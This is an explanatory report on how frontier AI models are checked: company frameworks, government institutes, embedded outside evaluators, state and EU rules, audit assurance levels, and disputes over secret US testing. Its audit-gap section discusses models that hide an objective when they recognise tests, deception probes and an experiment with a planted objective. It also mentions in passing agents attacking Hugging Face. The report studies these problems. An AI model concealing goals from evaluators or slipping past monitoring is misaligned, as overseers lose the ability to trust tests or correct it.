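Developers do most of the checking, under frameworks they write themselves, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities, thresholds for them, and the safeguards the company will add when a model crosses one. The company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, and it can rewrite the framework later.

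The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It can't compel a developer to take part.

Its American counterpart at NIST began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings the industry dislikes as a result, though others think the arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence. CAISSI also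 relies on partners with interests of their own. It developed DualChem with Scale. Meta, whose models might be graded on such a test, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work under contract with developers. Until recently they mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Staff may use a model inside the company long before the public can, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo wants developers to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to become one, but its point about timing holds regardless of who does the evaluating.

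In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised this kind of access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

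The companies that signed the White House accord in September are also due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. The accord is "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine.

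### What the rules require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, security agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

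The other three rules cover a wider range of catastrophic risks.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory. The order says that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. | Voluntary government testing |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They report serious incidents to the state. | Declaration |
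| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. | Declaration |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers that sign send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. | Declaration, review and, in many cases, independent testing |

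California's law gives the declaration some force by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the strictest duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use any. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside checks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

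Signing the EU code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through simulated attacks, and to reduce serious risks. A company that signs the code can skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the code's process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company may also find nobody because it offers poor terms. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine developers. Of the four rules, only the European ones let a regulator insist on a test.

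### Four levels of assurance

"Independent experts assessed the model" could mean that they spent a week sending it prompts or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company supplies | A system, for a limited time, with some non-public information | Whether claims about that system hold, if the company's information is right |
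| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says | More internal records and contact with staff | How well the company as a whole manages its risks |
| AAL-3 | Little | The full range of relevant systems and processes | The same with high confidence, though serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that depends on the company's honesty | Continuous checks that a dishonest company couldn't defeat | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor about anything important |

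Suppose a developer claims that its filters block nearly all requests for help with nerve agents. At AAL-1, an auditor attacks the filters on a version of the model the developer provides and reports how often she gets through. At AAL-2, she also reads the developer's test results, interviews the people who ran the tests, and asks whether any staff or customers use the model without filters. At AAL-3, she checks their answers against the developer's systems herself. At AAL-4, she could also rule out the possibility that the developer had hidden an unfiltered copy from her.

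Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models, meaning those within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. The example shows some of the reasons the top two levels aren't feasible yet. An auditor who can't assume the company is honest has to establish that the model she tested is the one in use, that the company told her about every training run and that nobody edited the logs. She could compare the computing power the company used with the training runs it declared. But the company runs the computers and keeps the records, so she would need usage logs from all its data centres, in a form the company can't alter. She would also see secrets worth billions of dollars, which few companies would show to an outsider without much better protection against leaks.

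Under the proposal, auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor settings that can change overnight.

### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that even excellent tests of a model's behaviour can't support some of the most important safety claims. Its central example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested gives the same test answers as a model without one, so no set of test answers can distinguish the two.

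They rank the access that a check could require on a five-step scale:

behavioural < outside-the-box < grey-box < white-box < state-embedded

With behavioural access, the tester sees only what the model does. Outside-the-box access adds documents, grey-box adds partial access to the model's internals, and white-box adds full access to them. A law's audit gap is the difference between the access that its accepted evidence depends on and the access that independent evaluators can routinely get. Seth and Sankarapu judge that special access arrangements could close the gap under Article 55, but that evaluators can't close the gap under SB 53 with the tools they now use at scale.

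The rating of SB 53 is the weakest part of the argument. The paper's table lists behaviour and documents as the accepted evidence under both laws, so SB 53's harsher rating depends on the paper's interpretation of what a claim about catastrophic risk implies. SB 53 requires developers to publish their assessments, but doesn't require them to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. The ratings also assume that evaluators have the same access they had in 2024 and 2025, before developers promised to embed them.

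The logical point holds despite these objections, but it applies fully only to a model that never fails to hide its objective. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 10%, and a test would expose such an objective 60% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If the model usually recognises tests, so that the test would expose the objective only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how likely the test is to expose a hidden objective, which nobody knows for a real model.

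Researchers can estimate that chance by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, three of four teams found the objective. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so the experiment is stronger evidence for deeper access in general than for any one method of reading internals. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

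Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to use probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The study used scenarios that researchers had designed, and a probe may miss a kind of deception it wasn't trained on. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods aren't yet mature enough to verify safety claims by themselves.

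### How outsiders can confirm a risk rating

The paper also accepts that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability. Outside testers can therefore confirm a high risk rating more easily than a low one.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives its new model the top risk rating for hacking, which it reserves for models that can break into well-defended networks without human help. An outside laboratory switches off the model's safeguards and has it attack a simulated company network with strong defences. The model takes over the network in 5 of 10 attempts.

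The successful attempts confirm the rating even though the other half failed, but they don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on. If the developer had rated the model harmless and all ten attempts had failed, the laboratory's agreement would have been much weaker evidence, because better testers might have succeeded.

### Why access isn't enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to give evaluators access. If nobody has agreed what an evaluator should check, she could spend three months in a developer's office, read every message and still produce nothing an outsider could rely on.

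Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify each one, and report the results publicly. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring covers every AI agent working inside the company. An evaluator can refute this by finding one agent that the monitoring misses. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

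More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. It also asks companies to give several organisations access and let them say where they disagree. This is especially valuable for safety claims, because a single agreed summary would hide those disagreements.

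These proposals still let the developer choose which claims to make. A company could make only modest claims and pass every check, so a regulator or standards body should set a minimum list of claims that developers must make.

### The dispute over secret testing

In August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the American government's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models. It sued over the framework on 1 September. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, without legislation and without saying how it decides (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

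On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). For the framework, it cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides reached an agreement in September.

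The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish its rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the strength of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. She wants the government to publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, how long a review can take, what the possible outcomes are, how to appeal, and, each year, how many models it reviewed and what it decided.

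The reviews may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export-control order in the summer of 2026, and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. She adds that companies could advertise that their models had completed the government's review. If the criteria and results stay secret, customers cannot tell what such a claim means.

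The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the NSA can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Because they depend on the government, they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

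In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) adds that nobody outside knows whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could end the British institute's pre-release tests of American models, just as CAISSI has stopped publishing its own.

### Before a release, a demonstration or a purchase

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Chinese-led group with contributors from several countries, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance. The following checks apply these recommendations to the three occasions.

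| Occasion | Declaration | Document review | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer publishes its safety claims, and the thresholds it set before testing. | Auditors review the company at AAL-1, or AAL-2 for the leading developers. | Required unless the model is clearly below every danger threshold |
| Public demonstration | The presenter names the version, its safeguards and any human help. | An outside engineer reads the evidence for any safety claim that officials will repeat. | Testers confirm that the system can't reach anything outside the demonstration. |
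| Government purchase | The vendor's safety claims become warranties. | The agency reads the audit report and checks that it covers the version on offer. | The agency tests the product with the data and permissions it will have in use. |

Before a release, testers should first switch the safeguards off to see what the model can do, and then attack the finished safeguards. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the second test is of little use, because users can train the refusals away and the developer can't recall the files. Testing should begin before staff use the model widely inside the company, which also leaves less to do in the final weeks before release.

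De Mooy would let the developer release the model if the review misses its deadline. That protects companies from officials who delay, but it also rewards a developer that hands over its evidence late, so the review period should start only once the testers have the access they need. A developer whose model is far behind the leading models could skip the outside test, since stronger models are already available, but someone other than the developer should confirm that the model is behind.

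A demonstration needs less checking than a purchase because the presenters control what the model does and for how long. If the model hasn't yet passed its release tests, the presenters should operate it themselves and keep it off the internet. Officials shouldn't describe the demonstration as proof of safety, because a model that refuses one dangerous request on stage may still comply with others.

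A government buyer should rely on the release tests rather than repeat the weapons tests, which need rare expertise and sometimes classified knowledge. It should focus its own effort on what is specific to the purchase. A model that is safe as a chatbot may do serious damage as an agent that can change benefit payments, and only the buyer knows which permissions it will grant.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Few large developers would give up government customers, so this could make voluntary testing nearly compulsory without a new law. The requirement would also let an administration punish a company it dislikes by withholding approval, and Allen writes that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies. Agencies should therefore publish their criteria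 before asking for bids, and give rejected vendors written reasons that they can challenge.
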